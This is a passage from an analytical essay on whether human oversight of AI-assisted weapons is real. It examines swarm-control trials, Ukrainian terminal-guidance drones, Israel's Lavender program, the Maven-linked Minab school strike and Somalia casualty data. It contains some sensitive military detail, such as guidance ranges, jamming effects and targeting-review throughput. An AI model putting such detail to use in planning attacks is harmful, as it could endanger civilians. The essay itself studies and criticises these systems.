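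The overload came in bursts. On the day important visitors came, the commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. Later in that shift, overload lasted more than three and a half minutes while the commander tried to work out which robots were still active. The longest burst of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the communications network kept failing. A commander who is overloaded for only 3 per cent of the time may therefore still be overloaded when something has gone wrong.

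In these trials, the team wrote a plan before each mission, and the commander supervised by releasing its phases one at a time. The commander could also call for a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building, and let the software choose the robots and their routes. Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University, where she works. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety problems and sometimes told the commander which tactics to use.

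Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. A robot's camera read each tag and looked it up in a table, and the commander then saw an icon on the map. Earlier exercises had included live video, but the team found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and robots often lost contact. Indoors, the robots had no contact at all. Adams and colleagues accept that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors and might give the commander more work.

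One decision in the exercise could have hurt somebody. The software sometimes assigned real drones to a task along with simulated ones, and safety staff were standing near the real ones. Knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew, one commander had to stop directing the swarm as a whole and pick out the simulated drones one by one. The workload became too much, and the commander described this kind of work as being "red lined". The same commander recalled "flying blind" while continuing to issue tasks when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

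OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, but not that one person can judge a hundred attacks. If 100 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes, the commander would have an average of six seconds to judge each attack. The commander could approve all the attacks as a group in the time it takes to approve one, but then the software would have chosen the individual targets.

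Enough reviewers can sometimes check even a large number of targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion essay on Ukraine, describes a targeting platform called Avengers that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. People still have to validate the targets, and the essay raises the question of when that validation becomes a fiction. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 100 hours, which three people could do in a working week. At five minutes each, they take 1,000 hours and about 25 people. Whether the validation is real depends on how long a proper check takes and how many reviewers the army assigns. A commander can control at least the number of reviewers, but once a swarm is in the air there may be no time to add more.

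### Uncrewed wingmen

Air forces are starting with far fewer drones per person. In February, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reported a trial in which an F-22 fighter pilot ordered one uncrewed jet to change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements. The organisers did not disclose details. The U.S. Air Force's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* describes another test, in which pilots managed XQ-58A drones in simulated combat.

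A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than the fan-out formula assumes, because she must also fly her own aircraft. If flying takes half her time, an operator who could manage four drones from a desk can manage two from a cockpit. The U.S. Air Force is more optimistic. Its *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* states that the XQ-58A flight reduced pilots' workload and that such aircraft let operators keep "strategic and ethical oversight". A drone could well save a pilot work by scouting ahead, but that doesn't show she could also check its targets, and "strategic" oversight might mean only choosing the mission.

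Trials are also moving from engineers to the people who would use these aircraft. Airmen from an experimental unit flew a series of sorties with the YFQ-44A, another uncrewed jet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Their results should be more realistic than those from OFFSET, which depended on two developers. But the exercise focused on launching and sustaining the aircraft, so it provides little evidence of how well a busy pilot would notice a wrong target.

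A pilot with one or two drone wingmen can probably give each of them some attention if they stay in contact, but many drones in Ukraine lose contact with their operators.

### Finishing an attack without the operator

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and the operator steers by its picture. Both sides jam the radio signals, and the picture often fails close to the target. Software called terminal guidance takes over the last part of the flight. In the simplest form, the operator finds a target and selects it on the screen. The software follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it, whether or not the operator is still in contact.

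One widely reported version, the TFL-1 made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde report. A drone flying at 25 metres a second, for example, would cover that distance in 16 to 20 seconds.

The operator may be able to break off the attack during those seconds if the link holds. If it fails, she can no longer correct a mistake, such as selecting the wrong vehicle by a slip of the hand or taking an ambulance for an army truck. She also cannot intervene if the software loses the object she selected and follows something else, or if the scene changes, for example because the soldiers in the target vehicle try to surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside it.

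These drones do not fit neatly into the usual categories. A person chooses the target, as with the homing missiles that armies have used for decades, so a drone of this simple kind is not an autonomous weapon system. But nobody can intervene in the final seconds, so the operator is then in much the same position as a human off the loop.

Software that finds targets as well as following them further weakens the operator's choice. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a Ukrainian report by Мартищенко, quotes a speaker who praises a system because the operator may not even see a target that the AI has already marked from a kilometre away. An operator who accepts such a mark may be unable to check it, since the software's appeal is that it detects what she cannot.

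Longer-range drones rely more on software. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry has described drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when satellite navigation fails. On the final approach, they switch to autonomous control and analyse live video to identify military equipment. The operator may then be choosing a place and a kind of target, well before anyone could see the particular vehicle.

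Russia appears to have gone further with some designs. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. She also writes that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapon systems. She does not say that the drones used against Kyiv chose their own targets, and guidance that only keeps a drone on course would be a much smaller step toward autonomy.

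### What the hit rates measure

According to Trench Art, terminal guidance spread on a large scale to short-range attack drones in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing ones in 2026. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that about 20 brigades use the TFL-1. Ukraine also uses similar guidance against other drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November.

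The evidence on accuracy is thinner. RBC-Ukraine and UAS Vision both report that all of the first ten TFL-1 test launches hit their targets. Even if the launches were independent and typical, ten hits out of ten would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 69 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A trial arranged to show off a product may not be typical of combat.

Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* reports a broader claim by the company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, that the system had made strikes two to four times as effective. Azhnyuk sells the product, and his claim is hard to interpret without the earlier success rate. If "effective" means hitting the target, a fourfold improvement is possible only where no more than a quarter of drones hit before. Heavy jamming could easily have pushed the rate that low, so an improvement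 that large is plausible on some parts of the front but impossible on others.

Soldiers disagree about how well the technology works. One who helped test the TFL-1 told Le Monde that it could track a moving target from 400 metres. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle on rough ground. The two may have used different products at different times. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) was also sceptical, but the technology has spread since then and part of that assessment is out of date.

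A hit rate also doesn't measure what matters most for human oversight, which is whether the person who selected the target chose correctly. A drone that hits an ambulance counts as a success if someone selected the ambulance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a pilot in the Kharkiv region told Reuters he could never have reached a target about 20 kilometres away, which appeared to be a Russian tank, without AI guidance. The guidance let him hit the target where jamming would otherwise have stopped him, but if he had misidentified it, the guidance also made his mistake more likely to cause harm.

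Accuracy still matters to civilians. A jammed drone without guidance may come down on whatever is below, so reliable guidance can prevent some accidents. To find out whether guidance reduces harm overall, investigators would have to compare what guided and unguided drones struck, including anything nobody meant to attack.

### Ukrainian reasons for dropping or keeping the final decision

The most pressing reason for more autonomy is the danger to operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, after Russia's drone unit Rubicon began hunting them. Evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days, and many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

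That aim does not by itself require a weapon to decide anything. Fedorov first wants to let people control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy coming later. Late in 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places. Remote control protects an operator about as well as autonomy does, as long as the link works. The shortage of soldiers is a stronger argument for autonomy, because remote control still needs operators. A country with too few of them may want each one to run several drones, and the limits on fan-out then apply.

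Jamming is the most direct reason. Designers could make a drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, which would leave the decision to a human. But in Ukraine, the enemy could then stop most attacks by jamming, so few soldiers would want such a drone. Some soldiers instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and the pilot from the 110th Brigade expected these to become more common. The cable keeps the operator in contact and cannot be jammed, so electronic warfare does not always force an army to choose between missing the target and giving up control.

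The case for letting drones fire without human approval of each shot is strongest in defence against other drones. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. According to the essay, when dozens of attackers arrive together, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire. This argument is persuasive when the only aircraft nearby are uncrewed, because an error then usually means a wasted interceptor or a lost friendly drone. It is weaker when helicopters or airliners share the sky, since an error could then kill the people aboard, as happened when the Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down friendly crewed aircraft. A supervisor can still halt the interceptors as a group, but is unlikely to stop a particular shot that takes a fraction of a second.

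Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike, and there are practical as well as moral reasons to keep to it. Munitions are scarce, so someone has to choose which targets are worth them, a job Avengers leaves to people. The software also makes errors that an operator can sometimes correct. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, found that Ukraine had made most of its progress in partial autonomy and that human oversight remained critical in decisions to engage.

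The drone maker The Fourth Law has published a five-stage plan that runs from terminal guidance to full autonomy, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. Kakissis (2026) reported in October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. A policy that a person must decide is easier to keep while the software is unreliable. If the software becomes better than tired operators at recognising tanks, Ukraine will have to say whether it wanted a human to decide for the sake of accuracy or for some other reason.

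### Whether a decision before launch is enough

People who defend these weapons often reply that a person still made the decision, but made it earlier. Armies have always worked this way to some extent. An artillery shell can be in the air for much of a minute, and the gunner cannot call it back if a bus turns into the road. Anyone who thinks 20 seconds without control is unacceptable for a drone has to explain why it is acceptable for a shell, which is usually less accurate.

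The time since a human last looked at the danger area matters, however, and so does how often civilians enter it. If they arrive at random, the chance that at least one arrival has occurred since the last look is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time since that look and T is the average time between arrivals, which might be about a day in one place and about an hour in another.

| Time since a person last saw the target area | Arrivals about once a day | Arrivals about once an hour |
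|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 86% |

The arrival rates are invented, but the table shows why "before launch" is too vague a description of when a human decided. Suppose an operator selects a vehicle on her screen and loses contact with the drone 20 seconds before impact, while an officer sends another drone to search an area two hours away. Both decided in advance, but the scene the operator's drone hits will be close to the one she decided about, whereas the officer's, if it is near a busy road, will probably have changed.

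A guided drone also differs from a shell because it follows a moving target, while a shell lands where the gunner aimed it. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds, which may take it from an open field into a village. The operator approved an attack in the field and might have refused one outside a house. Because the drone follows the truck, it is more accurate than a shell, but the operator's judgement about the surroundings is less reliable.

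The weapon itself causes some changes, so they are not random. Soldiers may surrender when they see a drone coming, and civilians may run towards a vehicle for shelter or away from it. These reactions come in the last seconds, when contact is most likely to fail. A calculation based on ordinary traffic will therefore underestimate the chance that the scene changes during a short gap in contact. Nobody can instruct the weapon in advance to spare soldiers who surrender unless it can recognise a surrender.

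A targeting decision can be out of date before launch, so its age should be measured from the last reliable information about the target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the American missile strike on a school in Minab. The school had been walled off from a military compound about ten years earlier. A working link to the missile would have helped only if someone using it had known this or had recognised the building as a school.

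Deciding on an attack beforehand is most defensible where little can change before the strike, such as against a warship far from other vessels or drones over an empty stretch of sea, and least defensible in a town. Limits on the area and duration of an attack, which the Geneva draft contemplates, would help by shortening the time between decision and strike and by keeping weapons away from places where people come and go. They would do less to protect someone who surrenders inside the permitted area. The philosophers who defend unwatched weapons have to accept that such a person may be attacked or show that a commander can foresee the surrender.

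## Gaza and Minab, where people approved targets that software proposed

Two of the gravest accusations that human oversight existed in name only concern decision-support systems. One is about Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza, and the other is about the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in Iran. Human judgement seems easiest to keep in systems like these, because people who approve names or buildings from a list can usually take longer than a drone operator in Ukraine, who may have 20 seconds to correct an error and no radio link to do it. They can also usually ask a colleague, and refusing a target seldom leaves anyone exposed to an incoming missile.

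### Twenty seconds a name

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, after talking to six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the program scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program alerted the army when a marked man entered his home, and aircraft often bombed him there with his family.

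One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women fighters. The officers put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent, which matched what staff found when they checked several hundred names by hand before the army approved wide use of the list. If they checked 300, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 per cent. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

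Checking a target's sex catches only some errors. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the reviewer would hear a woman's voice and drop the target, but if he had given it to his brother, the reviewer would hear a man and approve the strike. The officer told Abraham about reviewing dozens of targets a day and having "zero added value as a human". At 20 seconds each, sixty checks take 20 minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain the haste unless the officer had a lot of other work. The officers explained that the army did not require them to examine why the program had chosen someone.

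The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. A program that combines sources and ranks people could fit either description, so part of this dispute is about wording. The more serious dispute is about how officers checked the targets, and a written rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long they spent on each one.

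In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, on the first day of the war, the army had authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a much wider range of targets. That agrees with what Abraham's sources had said about permitted civilian deaths, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second checks or the 10 per cent error rate, which still rest on unnamed officers' testimony. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were more sceptical of software than Abraham's account suggests, though they were judging hypothetical strikes. If the army kept computer logs of when reviewers opened and approved each entry, releasing them would show how long the checks took.

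### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, several Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base, and the American military still listed it as a naval facility, although a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. Much of what the public knows about the record comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American planners develop targets from a 1980s database called MIDB, which analysts still update largely by hand. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and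 flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its MIDB entry.

The New York Times reported that the planners' imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the wall was built. If both dates are right, the old pictures probably showed that the building was no longer part of the base. Newer pictures might have made the school more obvious, but somebody would still have had to compare them with the label.

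The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported long-standing deficiencies in MIDB in 2020. MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The Army had let a similar gap develop before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when testers knew that the computer misclassified tracks but the crews did not.

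In the targeting process, Maven sat between the database and the commander. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to train algorithms to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone, satellite and radar feeds with written reports on one screen and helps staff choose targets. By the start of the Iran war, the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reported that the school site was among Maven's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

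Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Staff can also carry out "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. US Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

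| Step | What happened | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The building remained a naval facility on record | An analyst who updated the entry |
| Warning | An analyst flagged changes in a separate tool in 2019 | A link between the tool and the database |
| Earlier reviews | People looked at the building but left the entry alone | A comparison with recent pictures or maps |
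| Proposal | Maven recommended the site, according to Bloomberg | An automatic warning that the intelligence was old |
| Vetting | Unknown | A check against sources outside the database |
| Approval | A person probably approved the strike | A commander who asked what the building was used for now |

A person probably approved the target, but the Pentagon has not published a record of the approval. David Petraeus, a retired general who headed Central Command and then the CIA, said at a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. American doctrine makes that likely, but we can infer little from it about what the person saw on the screen, which matters more for judging whether the approval could have prevented anything.

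### The number of dead

Estimates of the death toll differ, although the two most detailed counts are within one of each other.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, 11 March 2026 | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |

The earliest figure comes from *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), and the other two come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The prosecutor counted 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one fewer than his total. Fifteen of the children in the UN's count were six years old. The UN figure is probably the best available, because it is the most recent and comes from investigators who answer to neither government.

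### Old data, missing staff or too much trust in AI

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran without giving evidence, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks of its own. Turse reported that by 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found that a US "targeting error" caused the strike. Officials that month blamed outdated data and human error. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. "Correlated" is an oddly weak word here, because according to Shalev only the United States was firing that missile in the war.

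In September, Bloomberg described the contents of the unpublished inquiry and added staff cuts and overreliance on AI to the causes. The Indian Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) similarly attributed the strike to old information and excessive dependence on AI.

These explanations could all be true. The outdated entry was the original error, a shortage of staff could explain why nobody corrected it, and overreliance on AI could explain why nobody questioned it when Maven recommended the site. It is harder to determine whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

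The Minab strike could have happened without Maven. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases meant to protect such sites still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target but failed to stop the strike. The Minab case is closely similar, including the doubt that never reached the right person. A naval building on an old target list would also have been an obvious choice for the first day of a war with Iran, whether people or software drew up the plan.

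Maven may still have made the old error more likely to cause deaths. Planners working by hand would probably have chosen fewer sites for the first day and spent longer on each file. A recommendation on a modern screen can also look more current than the database entry behind it. If Maven displayed the site without the date of the intelligence, reviewers lacked the clue most likely to make them suspicious. The charge of overreliance is much stronger if Maven displayed the date and the reviewer ignored it.

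"Overreliance" is also hard to prove, because it is unclear what contrary information the reviewer had access to. The approving officer apparently could not see the 2019 note, but might have been able to check a public map. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want programs to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps, which suggests that such comparisons were not routine. The reviewer may have trusted the system too much, but whoever designed the review may have provided no other source to check it against.

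The shortage of staff predates the recent cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Both statements are fair, but a commander can insist on verification immediately, while training enough people to do it well may take years. Shanahan did much to bring AI into American targeting, yet he directs his criticism mainly at the people and organisations around the software.

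### What investigators and lawmakers have found

The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March, and its investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The newspaper was relaying a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. That delay mattered because an inquiry into the people who launched the missiles will not necessarily explain a database entry that others had neglected for years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress wanted the investigation's results.

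They were still waiting on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but does not write laws, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. None spoke for Central Command or Palantir, so the hearing was better suited to raising that general concern than to finding out who had checked the school.

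A day later the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). That standard is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to examine abuses in Iran, and the same report accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That makes the mission hard to dismiss as sympathetic to the Iranian government. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

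The mission concluded that the United States meant to hit the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had hit it by accident. In Reason's terms, that intent makes the error a mistake rather than a slip. Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school building, which readers could take to mean that planners knew children were inside. The passages he quotes support the narrower conclusion that planners aimed at the building and did too little to find out what it was.

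The mission called that failure "beyond mere negligence" and said the United States had acted with recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. Commanders who never received the analyst's note could not have acted on it. But the Pentagon had known since at least 2020 that its target database was unreliable, and relying on it without an independent check could itself be reckless. Applying this standard to individuals is difficult because the people who knew how poor the database was may not have approved the strike.

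The Pentagon's own findings could help with that. By mid-October, its report had been nearly finished for months. Bloomberg reported then that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since the elections.

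### Reviewing a thousand targets

The witnesses worried about speed. Reviewing a thousand targets takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each, the pace that Abraham's source described.

| Time for each target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 |
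| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

Forty-two reviewers is a small number for the US military. If each cost $100 an hour, checking the whole list for 20 minutes a target would cost about $33,000, while a single Tomahawk costs somewhere around $2 million. The expense therefore doesn't justify a hasty review. Shanahan's account suggests that trained people are scarcer than money, and they may also have little time if a war plan requires the whole list on the first morning.

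Buildings don't move, however, so reviewers can check most of them before a war begins. Central Command did review its targets in advance, and people had looked at the Minab building more than once over the years. The thousand proposals on the first day therefore don't prove that anyone had only seconds to consider the school. The press reports don't give the time reviewers spent on each proposal, and some of the targets may have been familiar ones that the software only reordered.

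Extra time would not have saved the school if the reviewer had spent it comparing Maven's proposal with MIDB, because the two would have matched. A reviewer could make better use of 20 minutes by checking a recent satellite picture and a civilian map, and perhaps calling whoever last studied the site.

A target list that isn't updated becomes less accurate each year, even if few buildings change use. Suppose, for illustration, that one military building in a thousand becomes a school, a clinic or a home each year. After seven years without an update, about seven of every 1,000 buildings on the list would be civilian. A reviewer checking 1,000 entries would find more than 990 correct and could easily become less careful before reaching one of the seven.

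### Using AI to check the targets

Central Command has tightened its targeting process since the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Because an inquiry reportedly blamed the strike in part on overreliance on AI, using more of it makes more sense if the software does a different job, such as searching for evidence against a target that people or other software have already proposed.

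Suppose that a list of 1,000 buildings contains seven that have become civilian, and a program compares every entry with recent pictures and public maps. It flags six of the seven, along with 3 per cent of the valid targets, or about 30. Reviewing these 36 buildings for two hours each would take 72 hours, or a day's work for nine people. Reviewing the whole list in the same way would take 2,000 hours. Such a program can stop a wrong strike but cannot start one, like an electronic block on firing at a friendly aircraft.

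The seventh building is the weak point because the program has in effect cleared it, and a reviewer with 36 flagged entries to examine has little reason to open an unflagged one. Failing to check it would be an error of omission. Commanders could reduce this danger by having reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged targets, which would also show how often the program misses something.

The check must also draw on sources other than MIDB, which still listed the school as a naval facility. Linking the databases, as some targeting experts hope to do, would have revealed the 2019 note. But linked databases can also spread errors. If one analyst mislabels a building and several databases copy the label, a reviewer may count the copies as separate confirmations.

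Public maps also have gaps and errors, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a missile depot as a school. A flag should therefore lead to a human investigation rather than automatically cancel the strike. This returns the decision to trained analysts, who are in short supply, but they would have 36 buildings to consider instead of 1,000. Central Command has not published results that would show whether its own checks work this way.

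### Did Maven raise the death toll in Somalia?

A single strike cannot show whether targeting software makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for an answer in the early years of Project Maven. The study, a collaboration between The Intercept and Airwars, a group that collects reports of civilian harm, was published on 18 November. It relies on a recent book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the Pentagon introduced Maven's software at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017.

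Shabibi begins with a strike in Syria in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, lost an arm, and his two friends died. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

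If Barakat's account is true, the strike was wrong even though the software correctly detected a vehicle. A perfectly accurate detector would have produced the same alert. It was up to people to judge whether the men inside posed any danger, and the alert gave them a reason to judge quickly in the middle of a raid.

Shabibi compared the strikes in Somalia attributed to American forces in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

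| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. This doesn't rule out Maven as a cause of the increase in strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. Software that leads an air force to strike more often could increase the total harm even if it made each strike a little safer.

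The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians before Maven, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did afterwards. If strikes in both periods had been equally likely to harm civilians, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance roughly one time in four. The number of deaths per harmful strike did not clearly rise either, going from a little under three to about two and a half.

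Other changes came at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm each one did.

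The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived. They cover more than a third of Shabibi's "before" period and all of the "after" period, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The harm should have started rising in the spring of 2017 if the rules caused the increase, and in 2018 if Maven did. Monthly figures could help separate the two explanations, though with so few strikes a month the pattern might be hard to see.

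There is also some doubt about which strikes to count. A commentary on the air war that Hiiraan Online carried in 2024 called Airwars' Somalia data an important source, but warned that they can mislead people who ignore the uncertainty over whether American forces carried out a particular strike. Other forces bomb Somalia too, and the United States has passed off some of its covert strikes as other countries' work, so criteria loose enough to include those covert strikes will also include some that were not American.

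The estimated death toll depends heavily on the criteria for counting. Airwars' archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that declared or likely American actions since 2007 killed at least 91 civilians, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. Shabibi's two periods alone give a minimum of 104, so either the study includes weaker reports or Airwars has since revised its records. The same archive lists only five civilian deaths confirmed by American forces, so the official count is no more reliable.

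The largest gap is that the Pentagon classifies which strikes used Maven. Shabibi could divide the strikes only by date, so the "after" group may include many strikes in which nobody consulted the software. He acknowledges that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi's version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), has a headline that is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to infer more about the cause than he does.

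His claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate is better supported, but his data could not easily have shown such a reduction. If the looser rules would have doubled the harm per strike and Maven had cut it by a third, harm per strike would still have risen by a third, which is close to what he found. The result would have been the same if Maven had no effect and the looser rules caused the whole rise.

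Early Maven was unreliable. Manson reports that its first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. By 2024, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but its accuracy still fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Both sets of figures are out of date and measure how well software recognised objects in images, so they are weak evidence about the 2026 system, which also uses a language model to propose targets.

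Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks. The risks to Somalis were presumably no lower than the risks to people in those other wars. An army that tries out new software where outsiders pay least attention will learn least about the software's errors, because fewer journalists and investigators are there to report them.

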